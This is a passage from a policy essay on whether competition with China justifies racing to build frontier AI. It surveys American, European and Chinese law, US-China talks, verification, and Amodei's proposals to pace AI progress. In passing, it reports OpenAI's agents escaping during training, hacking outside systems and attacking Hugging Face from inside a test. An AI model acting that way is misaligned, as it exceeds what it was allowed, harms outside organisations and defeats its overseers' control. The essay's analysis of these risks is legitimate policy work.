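The case for racing is an argument from necessity, which excuses a harmful means only as long as no less harmful means would achieve the same end. A hiker caught in a blizzard may break into a locked cabin, but not if an open shelter stands beside it. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, included a similar condition in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. A state that breaks an obligation can plead necessity only if it had no other way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent peril. It cannot plead necessity if it contributed to the situation.

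An alternative to racing can be imperfect, but it must give enough protection, in time, and at less risk. In the first section's invented example, racing carried a 20% risk of disaster and slowing down alone carried 25%. Suppose an agreement would slow both sides and cut the rival's chance of causing a disaster from 40% to 15%. Suppose also that a rival who cheats unnoticed raises its chance of coming first from 50% to 70%.

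| Invented case | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|
| Leader races | 20% |
| Both sides keep an agreement to slow down | 12.5% |
| Rival cheats, and the leader finds out early | 25% |
| Rival cheats, and the leader finds out late | 31% |

If the leader would find out late that the rival had broken the agreement, the agreement beats racing only when the rival is more than about 60% likely to keep it. If the leader would find out early, 40% is enough. Inspection therefore makes an agreement worth trying with a rival the leader doesn't trust.

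A rule may not be binding, and even one that binds companies at home may give foreign governments no way to check compliance. A binding law is enough for an American company that fears a careless American competitor, because both companies answer to the same courts. A government that fears another state also needs a way to verify what that state is doing.

### American law, pledges and bills

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to the state. It also bars them from punishing staff who warn of catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. Illinois goes further by requiring independent audits of frontier models from January 2028, according to the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

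The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. They mostly hold companies to promises the companies wrote themselves. Under SB 53, a developer can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the change and gives its reasons, so the law would not have stopped the leading companies from retreating on their pledges to pause. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is also small for a company like Anthropic, whose leaked prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion.

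Opponents of state AI laws have tried to override them. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal them. Congress hasn't replaced them with a federal law either. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

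The federal government has nevertheless restrained American developers without a new statute. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, describes a "secret, de facto licensing system" that grew out of a 2 June executive order. The administration used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks, and OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. The framework's terms are not public, and it exempts Chinese open-weight models.

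The US government can evidently hold back a frontier release when it wants to, which weakens the claim that nobody can stop AI development. But it has held back American models and not Chinese ones, which is what advocates of racing say regulation does.

#### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the president's preferred name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. It says that developers of frontier models should have four layers of control:

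1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all this and receives reports from the teams and auditors.

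The accord covers training as well as deployment, including the stage at which OpenAI's agents escaped. None of its four layers limits how fast a company may advance. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. On the same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

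In July 2023, seven companies made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden White House, including outside testing before release. The 2026 accord goes further, particularly for boards and auditors, but it is also voluntary. The administration has since added some pressure through its Super Intelligence Force, which has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside auditors. It is unclear what would happen to a company that missed the deadline. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, leads the force.

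#### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress have made three proposals that would do much more, but none is law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish tests for advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
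|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main demand on developers | Testing, but no binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Government safety standards, before internal use as well as release |
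| Limits on the speed of progress | Not directly | Not directly | The government could set them |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the alternative that critics of racing want. Under the bill, CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, could limit how fast capabilities grow and require companies to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people.

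The bill is still a discussion draft, with one Republican backer. The government's emergency powers to halt development would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027 and Trump signed it, those measures would begin in July 2028. The 18-month delay is about three times China's current lag, and it would end in the year by which Anthropic expects transformative AI.

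### European and Chinese law

The European Union's AI Act covers any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document their models, publish a summary of their training data and adopt a copyright policy. Developers of the most powerful models also have to test them for serious risks, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

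The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties, with fines, in August 2026. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The EU delayed a different part of the Act, moving the main duties for high-risk uses such as hiring from August 2026 to December 2027 or later.

Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from American and Chinese developers that sell in Europe, and can test their models. These powers are the closest thing in force to cross-border inspection. But the Act excludes military uses and most research and testing done before a model goes on the market, so it does little to limit a race inside laboratories.

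China regulated generative AI earlier than the United States did. Its interim measures, in force since August 2023, require providers of public services that could influence opinion to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Later rules require labels on AI-generated content, and a revised cybersecurity law added a general article on AI in January 2026. Like Europe, China mostly regulates what reaches users, and the interim measures don't apply to a company that develops a model without offering it to the Chinese public.

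The State Council put a general AI law on its legislative plan in 2023, but China still doesn't have one. On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency said it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*. These standards could cover training and internal use, depending on how the government writes them.

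That month, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The essay doesn't set policy, and Beijing may think the danger is most likely to come from American labs. Still, the essay is hard to reconcile with the view that China's leaders see AI only as a prize. The Party wants above all to stay in power, which gives it its own reasons to fear AI that nobody controls.

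| Rule or agreement | State of play in December 2026 | Does it bind? | What could a rival state check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws in the US | California's in force, New York's and Illinois' from January 2027 | Yes | What companies publish |
| White House accord | Signed | No | What companies publish |
| Federal bills | Not law | Not yet | Nothing yet |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | In force | Yes | What companies and the Commission publish |
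| China's generative AI rules | In force | Yes | Very little |
| US-China incident channel | Agreed | No | Only what the other side reports |

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that the two delegations planned a protocol of best practices to keep criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models. This was the easiest place to start, since both governments can agree to keep AI from third parties without limiting themselves.

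Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, ruled out a pause on 8 September: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Nobody has tested this prediction, because neither government has publicly offered the other a mutual slowdown. A Chinese official could quote Bessent to show that the Americans won't pause either.

Around the beginning of September, China's state broadcaster, CCTV, published a post that observers read as Beijing's terms for talks. The post's two conditions, as the Center for American Progress summarises them, are that negotiators separate genuine security threats from technological competition, and that the United States first show that its rules work on its own companies, for example through third-party audits. The post also raised the possibility of joint testing and regulation of capabilities that could cause serious harm. The think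 tank believes that the United States has already met most of the second condition. That is too generous, since the accord is voluntary and the Illinois audits don't begin until 2028, but the condition does make stricter American law a bargaining offer to China as well.

Amodei's call on 12 September for the industry to slow down got a hostile reception in Beijing because he also asked Washington to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The Chinese commerce ministry responded to the chief executive's blog post as if it were White House policy. It took the post as more evidence that America wants "technological hegemony" in AI, according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

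Chinese experts were also critical. In Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), the technology commentator Xiang Ligang calls it contradictory to say that pacing will need China's cooperation while trying to hold China back. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University points out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Global Times is a state-run newspaper and chose its experts accordingly, but Xiang has a point. A plan to slow China down until America's lead is safe, and only then seek its cooperation, gives China little reason to help with the first stage. Beijing's reaction shows that it rejects limits designed to widen the American lead, but not whether it would accept limits that applied equally to both countries.

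Xi's state visit to Washington later that month produced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for the two governments to warn each other about incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating. The two governments' accounts differ slightly. The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", while the Chinese State Council's statement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), calls it AI throughout.

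The channel resembles a Cold War hotline, but Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it isn't clear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using it. As of mid-November, neither side had said who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow development.

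Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This would considerably extend the November 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But neither side has explained how the new agreement would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026), and the official Chinese account mentions only Xi's call for coordination on security risks and for AI to remain under human control (Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026).

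At the same gathering, Trump said that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged coordination on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). Xi risked little by urging coordination while Trump was rejecting global rules, but his position makes it harder to blame China alone for the lack of an agreement. The two presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

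Britain is trying to bring in more countries. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced that the UK would use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Britain persuaded both the United States and China to sign a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in November 2023, but that declaration was not binding, and the compact is so far only a proposal. Burnham has also indicated that a British AI law should wait for international principles.

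### What the two countries could verify

Each country can already learn a fair amount about the other without the other's permission. Anyone can download an open-weight model and test it, as American and British government testers did with Kimi K3. Large data centres are visible from space and need a great deal of power, so outsiders can roughly estimate their computing capacity. Sales records show where many advanced chips went, although smuggling and renting through other countries leave gaps.

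None of this shows what a data centre is doing. The same chips can train a new model, serve customers or run thousands of AI researchers, and these uses look the same from a satellite. Outsiders also can't see how capable an unreleased model is, or whether a developer has found a way to get more from the same chips. The American public badly underestimated the Hugging Face attack until OpenAI and outside investigators published their reports, and a foreign government would have had even less information.

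Some agreements would therefore be much easier to verify than others. A promise not to publish the weights of models that pass a certain test for dangerous biology would be fairly easy to check, because publishing weights is a public act. The harm would already have happened, but each side would know that the other had cheated. A limit on the size of training runs would need inspectors, or chips that keep records. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would have to show inspectors a training record consistent with those snapshots. The United States and China have no such arrangement.

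A limit on recursive self-improvement would be even harder to verify, because it depends on how much of the research inside a company is done by AI. The new promise about military AI is also hard to verify, since a drone that waits for human approval can look just like one that doesn't. The incident channel relies entirely on governments being willing to report, and a lack of reports could mean that nothing has happened or that somebody is hiding it.

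Imperfect verification can still be useful. If cheating would take a year to produce a significant advantage, inspectors who usually detect it within three months would protect the leader quite well. But if a hidden project could produce an overwhelming advantage within weeks, even good inspectors might be too late. Belief in such a sudden runaway makes racing look urgent and an agreement look unsafe. Inspections should therefore be set up before AI progress becomes that fast.

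### Whether the China argument has delayed regulation

Advocates of racing can hardly use the lack of alternatives as an excuse if they have helped to prevent those alternatives. Transformer traces how technology companies have cited competition with China to oppose regulation since at least 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restrictions on facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI". The following year, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund that raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that would help China gain AI superiority.

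The companies' intention is clear enough, but the effect of their lobbying is harder to establish. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 mainly because he thought it regulated models by their size rather than by how people used them. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires less. The lobbying may have delayed a law by a year and made it weaker, but opponents also argued that SB 1047 would hurt start-ups and open-source developers, and no one can separate the lobbying's effect from that of those arguments.

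The clearest federal case has a similar problem. In October 2023, Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, the same day that DeepSeek released R1. Sacks said that R1 proved Trump right, because the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". But the Republican platform had promised the repeal six months before R1's release, so Sacks was using R1 to justify a decision the party had already made.

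Talk of a race may have done more damage to diplomacy. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a conference in Shanghai said the first line of America's AI Action Plan, about a race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China who argue for guardrails. This is one person's remark, but it describes a plausible mechanism. Transformer isn't a disinterested source, because its main funder has close links with Anthropic and supports work on catastrophic risks, though much of its evidence consists of public statements.

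The argument has also led to some regulation. Fear of China produced the export controls, which are among the strictest rules the US government has applied to AI. Officials who invoke China have been willing to restrict the industry when the restriction hurts China more. The argument has mainly worked against rules that would slow American companies, and an alternative to racing would need those rules.

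### Whether racing has lost its excuse

An American company that fears careless American competitors has lost most of the excuse it had for racing in 2023. The SAFE AI Act would bind all of them at once and could limit how fast they advance, so no company would have to fall behind by being careful. The act is still only a discussion draft, and a company may reasonably say that it can't stop until the rules are law. But that excuse now depends on what the company does to get such a law passed. A company that lobbies against binding rules is helping to keep its competitors free to be reckless, which is the reason it gives for racing.

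Malicious individuals and groups are a harder case. American law could keep American developers from publishing dangerous weights, but the best open-weight models are Chinese. The protocol that the United States and China discussed in May is aimed at this danger. It would do much more good if it covered open releases. Moonshot and DeepSeek have already accepted in principle that some abilities should spread slowly.

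Law and agreements are not yet an alternative to racing against the Chinese government. Advocates of racing are right that no American or European statute can stop a Chinese training run, and that a hotline isn't a treaty. An American law that slowed only American companies could even worsen the original problem if the lead were small and China kept going. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved after the third summit of the year. Those disputes would complicate any deal.

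But the lack of a treaty is not enough to meet the necessity condition. The United States has not openly proposed mutual limits, has publicly opposed global rules, and has said in advance that China would refuse. It can't know that agreement is impossible until it has made an offer that China could accept without falling further behind. Even without a treaty, not every kind of racing is justified, because better security against theft and tighter export controls would also protect an American lead.

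## Whether the argument now requires its holders to slow down

The race rationale excuses building dangerous AI on the grounds that a worse rival would otherwise get ahead, so a change in the rival or in the danger can remove the excuse. Some of these stopping conditions require a developer to stop, because building frontier AI at all would make disaster more likely than leaving it to others. Others require it only to slow down, because a careful developer at the frontier still helps but its hurry adds more danger than it removes. The weakest only allow it to slow down, because doing so wouldn't let anyone worse get ahead, but the race rationale doesn't require it to.

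A company that admits haste is dangerous can't treat slowing down as optional for long. If it could slow down safely, competition with a rival would no longer justify the extra risk, and it would need another reason to hurry, such as profit or the benefits of getting AI sooner. Those benefits matter personally to Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But the case for getting medical benefits sooner doesn't depend on competition with China.

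### Rotblat's condition

Joseph Rotblat described his own condition for stopping in "Leaving the Bomb Project", a 1985 essay in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He had worked on the atomic bomb because he thought only the threat of retaliation could keep Hitler from using one. Late in 1944 he learned that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, and he asked to leave Los Alamos. Most of his colleagues stayed, and the most common reason they gave him was curiosity about whether the bomb would work.

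Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project after learning that Germany had abandoned its bomb program. Nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic is in his position, because no Chinese developer has abandoned frontier AI. But the argument could also reverse if the rival turned out to be less dangerous than it seemed, or if the leader's own work turned out to be more dangerous than it seemed.

Rotblat's essay also shows how a project can continue after its original reason is gone, because a new rival replaces the old one. He recalled General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, saying in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Anthropic's 2023 case for building at the frontier did not mention China, but its 2026 case for an American lead is largely about China. The change may be a reasonable response to events, but an argument about the Chinese Communist Party needs new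 evidence beyond what supported the earlier argument about careless companies.

### The conditions companies have written down

| Document | Trigger | What the company says it would do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter (2018) | A safety-conscious project that shares its values comes close to building AGI first | Stop competing with that project and start helping it |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025) | Another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Possibly adjust its own requirements |
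| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (February 2026) | Anthropic leads the race and thinks the risk of catastrophe is significant | Delay development |
| Amodei's November 2026 essay | Anthropic comes to believe that AI can't be built safely | Stop |

The Charter's clause is the only one that would make a company stop competing. It gives a typical trigger, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028, so by that forecast a project could already meet the test. OpenAI has shown no sign of invoking the clause, and OpenAI itself decides whether a competitor shares its values.

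The Preparedness Framework allows OpenAI to require less of itself if a rival is careless. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Anthropic's promise to delay applies only while it is ahead. If two companies made that promise and were roughly level, each could conclude that the other was ahead, and neither would have to delay.

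In November, Amodei wrote in a parenthesis that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is a real stopping condition, but it includes no test for when it has been met, and it requires too strong a conclusion before stopping. It might be possible to build AI safely in ten years but not in two. The case for racing fails long before anyone has to conclude that safe AI is impossible. In the invented example where the rival had a 40% chance of causing a disaster, racing stopped making sense once the hurried leader's own chance passed about 21%.

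### Why Amodei changed his mind

In an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei called the argument that China would jump ahead if America slowed itself down "absolutely correct". A year later, he still thought a slowdown was basically impossible because autocracies would carry on without democracies, according to Puel's *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* (2026). By 12 September 2026, he wanted companies to improve their models more slowly.

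Amodei changed his estimate of the danger of hurrying, although China's behaviour had not changed much in those months. His reasons were the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and recursive self-improvement, which he feared could outpace people's ability to understand and control AI.

He still thinks 2023 was too early for a pause, because that year's models could not act coherently as agents or do much deceiving, cheating or hacking, so researchers had little to study. He now thinks an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. In January, Amodei had already written in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the world was "considerably closer to real danger" than it was in 2023.

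This is a reasonable account of what technical researchers could have done in 2023, but it leaves out everyone else. Legislators and diplomats could have used six months that year to start on audits, inspections and incident reporting. That work didn't require a model that could cheat, and most of it was still unfinished three years later.

Amodei's plan has three steps, which he says need not happen strictly in order:

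1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access like that of an employee, so that they can check its training as well as its finished models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult without government support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

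Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Puel says no laboratory had promised unilateral measures before, but calls the measures modest.

According to Bauschard, he also said that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead Chinese projects, because China could pull ahead if they slowed further. This changes the race rationale considerably, since it treats the lead as something to use for safety rather than just increase. A leader that uses none of its lead this way can no longer say that it is racing for safety's sake.

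The November sequel proposes a law that would require companies to assess the risks of each new frontier model before training it or using it internally, submit to outside testing, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement and let the government block training or release when the risk is unacceptable.

Amodei treats recursive self-improvement as a matter of degree. At one end, companies have used AI for years to write data-filtering code and make their chips' calculations more efficient. At the other, a model would build its successor, which would build the next, with no human involvement or understanding. He thinks AI can't do this yet but may soon, and that it would be a dangerous mistake for any company to try. Under his speed limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve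 future ones, and a regulator could extend the wait.

The speed limit also affects the case for building frontier AI first. A six-month lead matters most if self-improving AI could quickly make it insurmountable. A company that refuses to let its AI improve itself that quickly has given up the fastest route to an insurmountable lead. It can still worry that a Chinese company would take that route, but then its aim is to stop anyone from taking it, and a six-month lead is useful only if it helps achieve that aim.

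### How much time the lead can buy

Amodei's limit can be turned into a rough calculation, with progress measured in months of work at the leader's full speed. Chinese developers have kept a fairly steady lag, so the calculation assumes that they also advance by one month each month. The variable *s* is the fraction of full speed at which the leader now runs, and *d* is the share of the Chinese developers' progress that depends on the leader.

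When the leader slows to *s*, the independent part of the rival's progress continues at 1 − *d*, and the dependent part falls to *d*·*s*. The rival's speed is then 1 − *d* + *d*·*s*. Subtracting the leader's speed, *s*, gives the rate at which the gap closes, which is (1 − *d*)(1 − *s*). A lead of *L* months therefore lasts

*L* / ((1 − *d*)(1 − *s*)) months

This section uses seven months for *L*, which is slightly above the central estimate for public models and within the six to nine months that the writer Dan Wang gives in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*.

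| Leader's speed | Rival fully independent (*d* = 0) | *d* = ⅓ | *d* = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-quarters | 28 months | 42 months | 56 months |
| Half | 14 months | 21 months | 28 months |
| Full stop | 7 months | 10½ months | 14 months |

The table overstates the advantage of gentle slowing over a halt. At half speed for 14 months, the leader does seven months' work and arrives seven months late, the same delay as a full stop of seven months. Whatever the speed, the total delay before the rival draws level is *L*/(1 − *d*), so the leader can choose only how quickly that delay accumulates.

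With a seven-month lead over a rival whose pace doesn't depend on theirs, American companies can't gain even the one-year delay that is the shorter of the two Amodei wants. Gaining one year requires *d* to be at least 0.42, and gaining two requires at least 0.71. His hope of an extra year or two therefore depends on Chinese developers being held back when American ones slow down, or on export controls lengthening the lead.

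*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that a US slowdown would also hold back Chinese developers, because they would have weaker American models to distil, and worse algorithms and models to steal. Two crude estimates put *d* near one half. The first is that distillation may account for about half of Chinese progress since DeepSeek's R1. The second uses Parrack's estimate that greater compute makes a leading American company's research 1.9 times as fast as a Chinese counterpart's. If that is right, the Chinese company must get nearly half of its speed from something besides its own research, because otherwise the lag would have grown.

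The formula is too optimistic about the first months, however, because Chinese developers could keep copying what already exists. In the copying model used earlier, a dependent rival catches up with a stationary leader in nine months instead of six, which corresponds to a *d* of about one third. The size of the lead is just as uncertain. With a *d* of one half, a three-month lead gives a delay of only six months, while a nine-month lead gives eighteen. The lead could also disappear immediately if a model's weights were stolen.

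American companies have much shorter leads over one another. If a company's nearest competitor is a month behind and doesn't depend on it, the company can delay by one month before losing its lead.

### When to spend it

A leading developer might wait to slow down until the end, when models are most dangerous and researchers can learn most from them. The blogger Scott Alexander has defended leaving room for such a plan, which he calls Plan C. Under this plan, alignment-minded companies would race to widen their lead, pause together just before AI becomes dangerous, work on making one system safe, and release it at the last moment before less careful companies catch up.

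In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that accelerating now and intending to be careful later has much the same effect as openly trying to dominate. He asks whether a policy would make the world better if everyone followed it. If every company and government that considers itself the good side follows this one, they all accelerate, and each may believe just as sincerely that it ought to win.

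A supporter of Plan C can answer that the sides aren't equally good, and that treating them as equals would hand the future to the less scrupulous. That is a fair reply to the moral argument, but the plan also has practical problems. The companies would have to recognise the critical moment and agree to pause when success looked closest. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from inside a test, before anybody had identified a critical moment. If AI is speeding up its own development, the last few months of a lead will bring much more progress than the first few, and mistakes about timing will do more harm.

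A company with a lead has reason to give up some of it early. Embedded evaluators, secure data centres and tested monitoring take time to set up, and a company that has never slowed down voluntarily is unlikely to do it well for the first time in an emergency.

### Whether the United States can afford it

In an essay for Forethought, a research organisation, Parrack accepts that pacing would make AI safer and asks how it would affect American security. Parrack has in mind measures such as capping the compute that companies devote to frontier research, while letting them continue to sell and use AI. Parrack concludes that the United States can do this without endangering its security because its real advantage is a lead of several years in compute, not a few months in research.

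Parrack first suggests that pacing might not slow a company down overall, much as a runner who starts steadily may finish sooner. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release set OpenAI back by weeks to months in 2026, and it notified more than 100 organisations that its agents might have misbehaved on their systems. But the argument works better for a mild slowdown, because a company that runs at half speed for a year loses six months of progress, and avoiding a few setbacks would recover only part of that time.

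A slower pace would also give companies time to protect themselves against espionage. This may be Parrack's best point, since a country that can steal the leader's model doesn't need to build a better one. But somebody has to pay for better security, and a slowdown would not make companies do so unless the agreement or law behind it included that requirement.

The argument from compute concerns what the United States could do at a slower pace. If research speed grows with the square root of compute, an American company with 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart could match its speed using about 29% of that compute. If it used twice as much compute for research as its counterpart, it would advance about 1.4 times as fast and could devote its remaining compute to safety, security and customers. Parrack adds that the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers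 as China even if both had equally good models. If China put half its compute into research and one American company matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much compute left as China for everything else. It would still have 14 times as much if four American companies each used as much compute for research as China.

The essay raises three objections. One is that China might pool its compute while American companies can't. By Parrack's figures, an American company with a fifth of US compute would have almost twice as much as all of China. But its lead over a pooled Chinese effort would be far smaller than its lead over any single Chinese company, and four or five American companies would be repeating one another's experiments. Government permission to cooperate on safety and security would help, and Amodei asks for something like this in his second step.

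The most serious of the three objections is that export controls might fail while American companies are slowing down. In the scenario where Washington bargains the controls away and China makes many more chips, Rhodium expects the American advantage to shrink to about three to one by 2030. If the gap between individual companies shrank in the same proportion, the American company would have only about 1.2 times as much compute, and its research would be less than 10% faster. Slowing down doesn't cause the controls to fail, but American companies can slow down for long and stay ahead only while the controls hold. If the government loosened them to please Nvidia or Beijing, it would reduce the same lead that slowing down uses up.

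The United States might also lose its lead by accident, because nobody knows the lag to within a few months and Chinese companies may have models they haven't shown. A sensible government would therefore keep part of the lead in reserve and speed up again if the gap closed faster than expected. With research 1.9 times as fast, an American company that fell one month behind could catch up in a little over a month, and it could also learn from Chinese open-weight models. Catching up would not help if a lead of a few weeks were enough for a runaway. But in that case the present lead is also far too short to be safe, and racing won't reliably make it long enough.

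### Too slow for some critics and too fast for others

In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) argues that slowing down would let China win the AI race. He thinks a country can win by owning the open-weight model that everyone builds on or by reaching superintelligence first, and that Amodei's plan threatens America's chances of doing either. China is already ahead in open-weight models. People downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models three billion times in six months, and Leavy argues that inspections, release tests and a requirement that somebody can always withdraw a model would leave no room for an American equivalent.

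Leavy has identified a real drawback of the plan. Owners can't withdraw open models, which anyone can download, so the plan would make it harder for American companies to compete in developing countries. Leavy's objection about superintelligence is weaker, because Amodei's plan explicitly limits the slowdown to the length of the lead. Doubts that politicians could measure the lead or end the slowdown in time are objections only to careless pacing. The two ways of winning also conflict, because a country that openly published the world's most capable model would be giving it to China.

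The opposite criticism is that Amodei's limit is far too low. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that learning to align superintelligent AI with high confidence will take many years, so no American lead is long enough. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants to reverse Amodei's order by having the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Development would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

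Even this position keeps a small part of the case for racing as a fallback. The disagreement with Amodei is about who should go first and how much time safety needs. The lead, extended by export controls and China's dependence, might be just long enough if safety needs one or two years, but only an agreement can provide five or ten. If that much time is needed, a plan that treats agreement as its hardest and least certain step lacks its most important part.

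Lifland's group has estimated the effect of Amodei's speed limit, a 60-to-90-day waiting period. If companies applied it to every improvement in their models from January 2027, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty, but they suggest that the proposal would use up perhaps a third to two-thirds of a seven-month lead, which is modest even by Amodei's own principle. The regulator could lengthen the wait, and Amodei's proposal to block unsafe training might add further delay.

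The same group prefers to limit compute. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies disclose how they use their compute, that an auditor check the disclosures, and that companies then shift compute from improving capabilities to safety research and serving customers. In the paper's example, capabilities research falls from 64% of a company's compute to 19%. By the square-root rule, the company would then progress at a little over half its previous speed. Larsen and Dean estimate that a stricter cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay the explosive phase of AI progress by about a year. They think a year would probably not be enough to prevent a disaster, and that it should be used to build something more durable.

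Another problem with a limit equal to the American lead is that it can't serve as the terms of an agreement with China, though it can justify what the United States does alone. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place. An offer to slow American companies only while they stay ahead would look like that kind of deal to Beijing. Salib thinks the United States must be prepared to threaten to throttle China's AI development to get a mutual deal.

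### Which stopping conditions have been met

Each premise of the race rationale has its own stopping condition, and the result depends on whose hands the argument is about.

| Premise | Fact that would undo it | China | Careless American companies | Malicious individuals and groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
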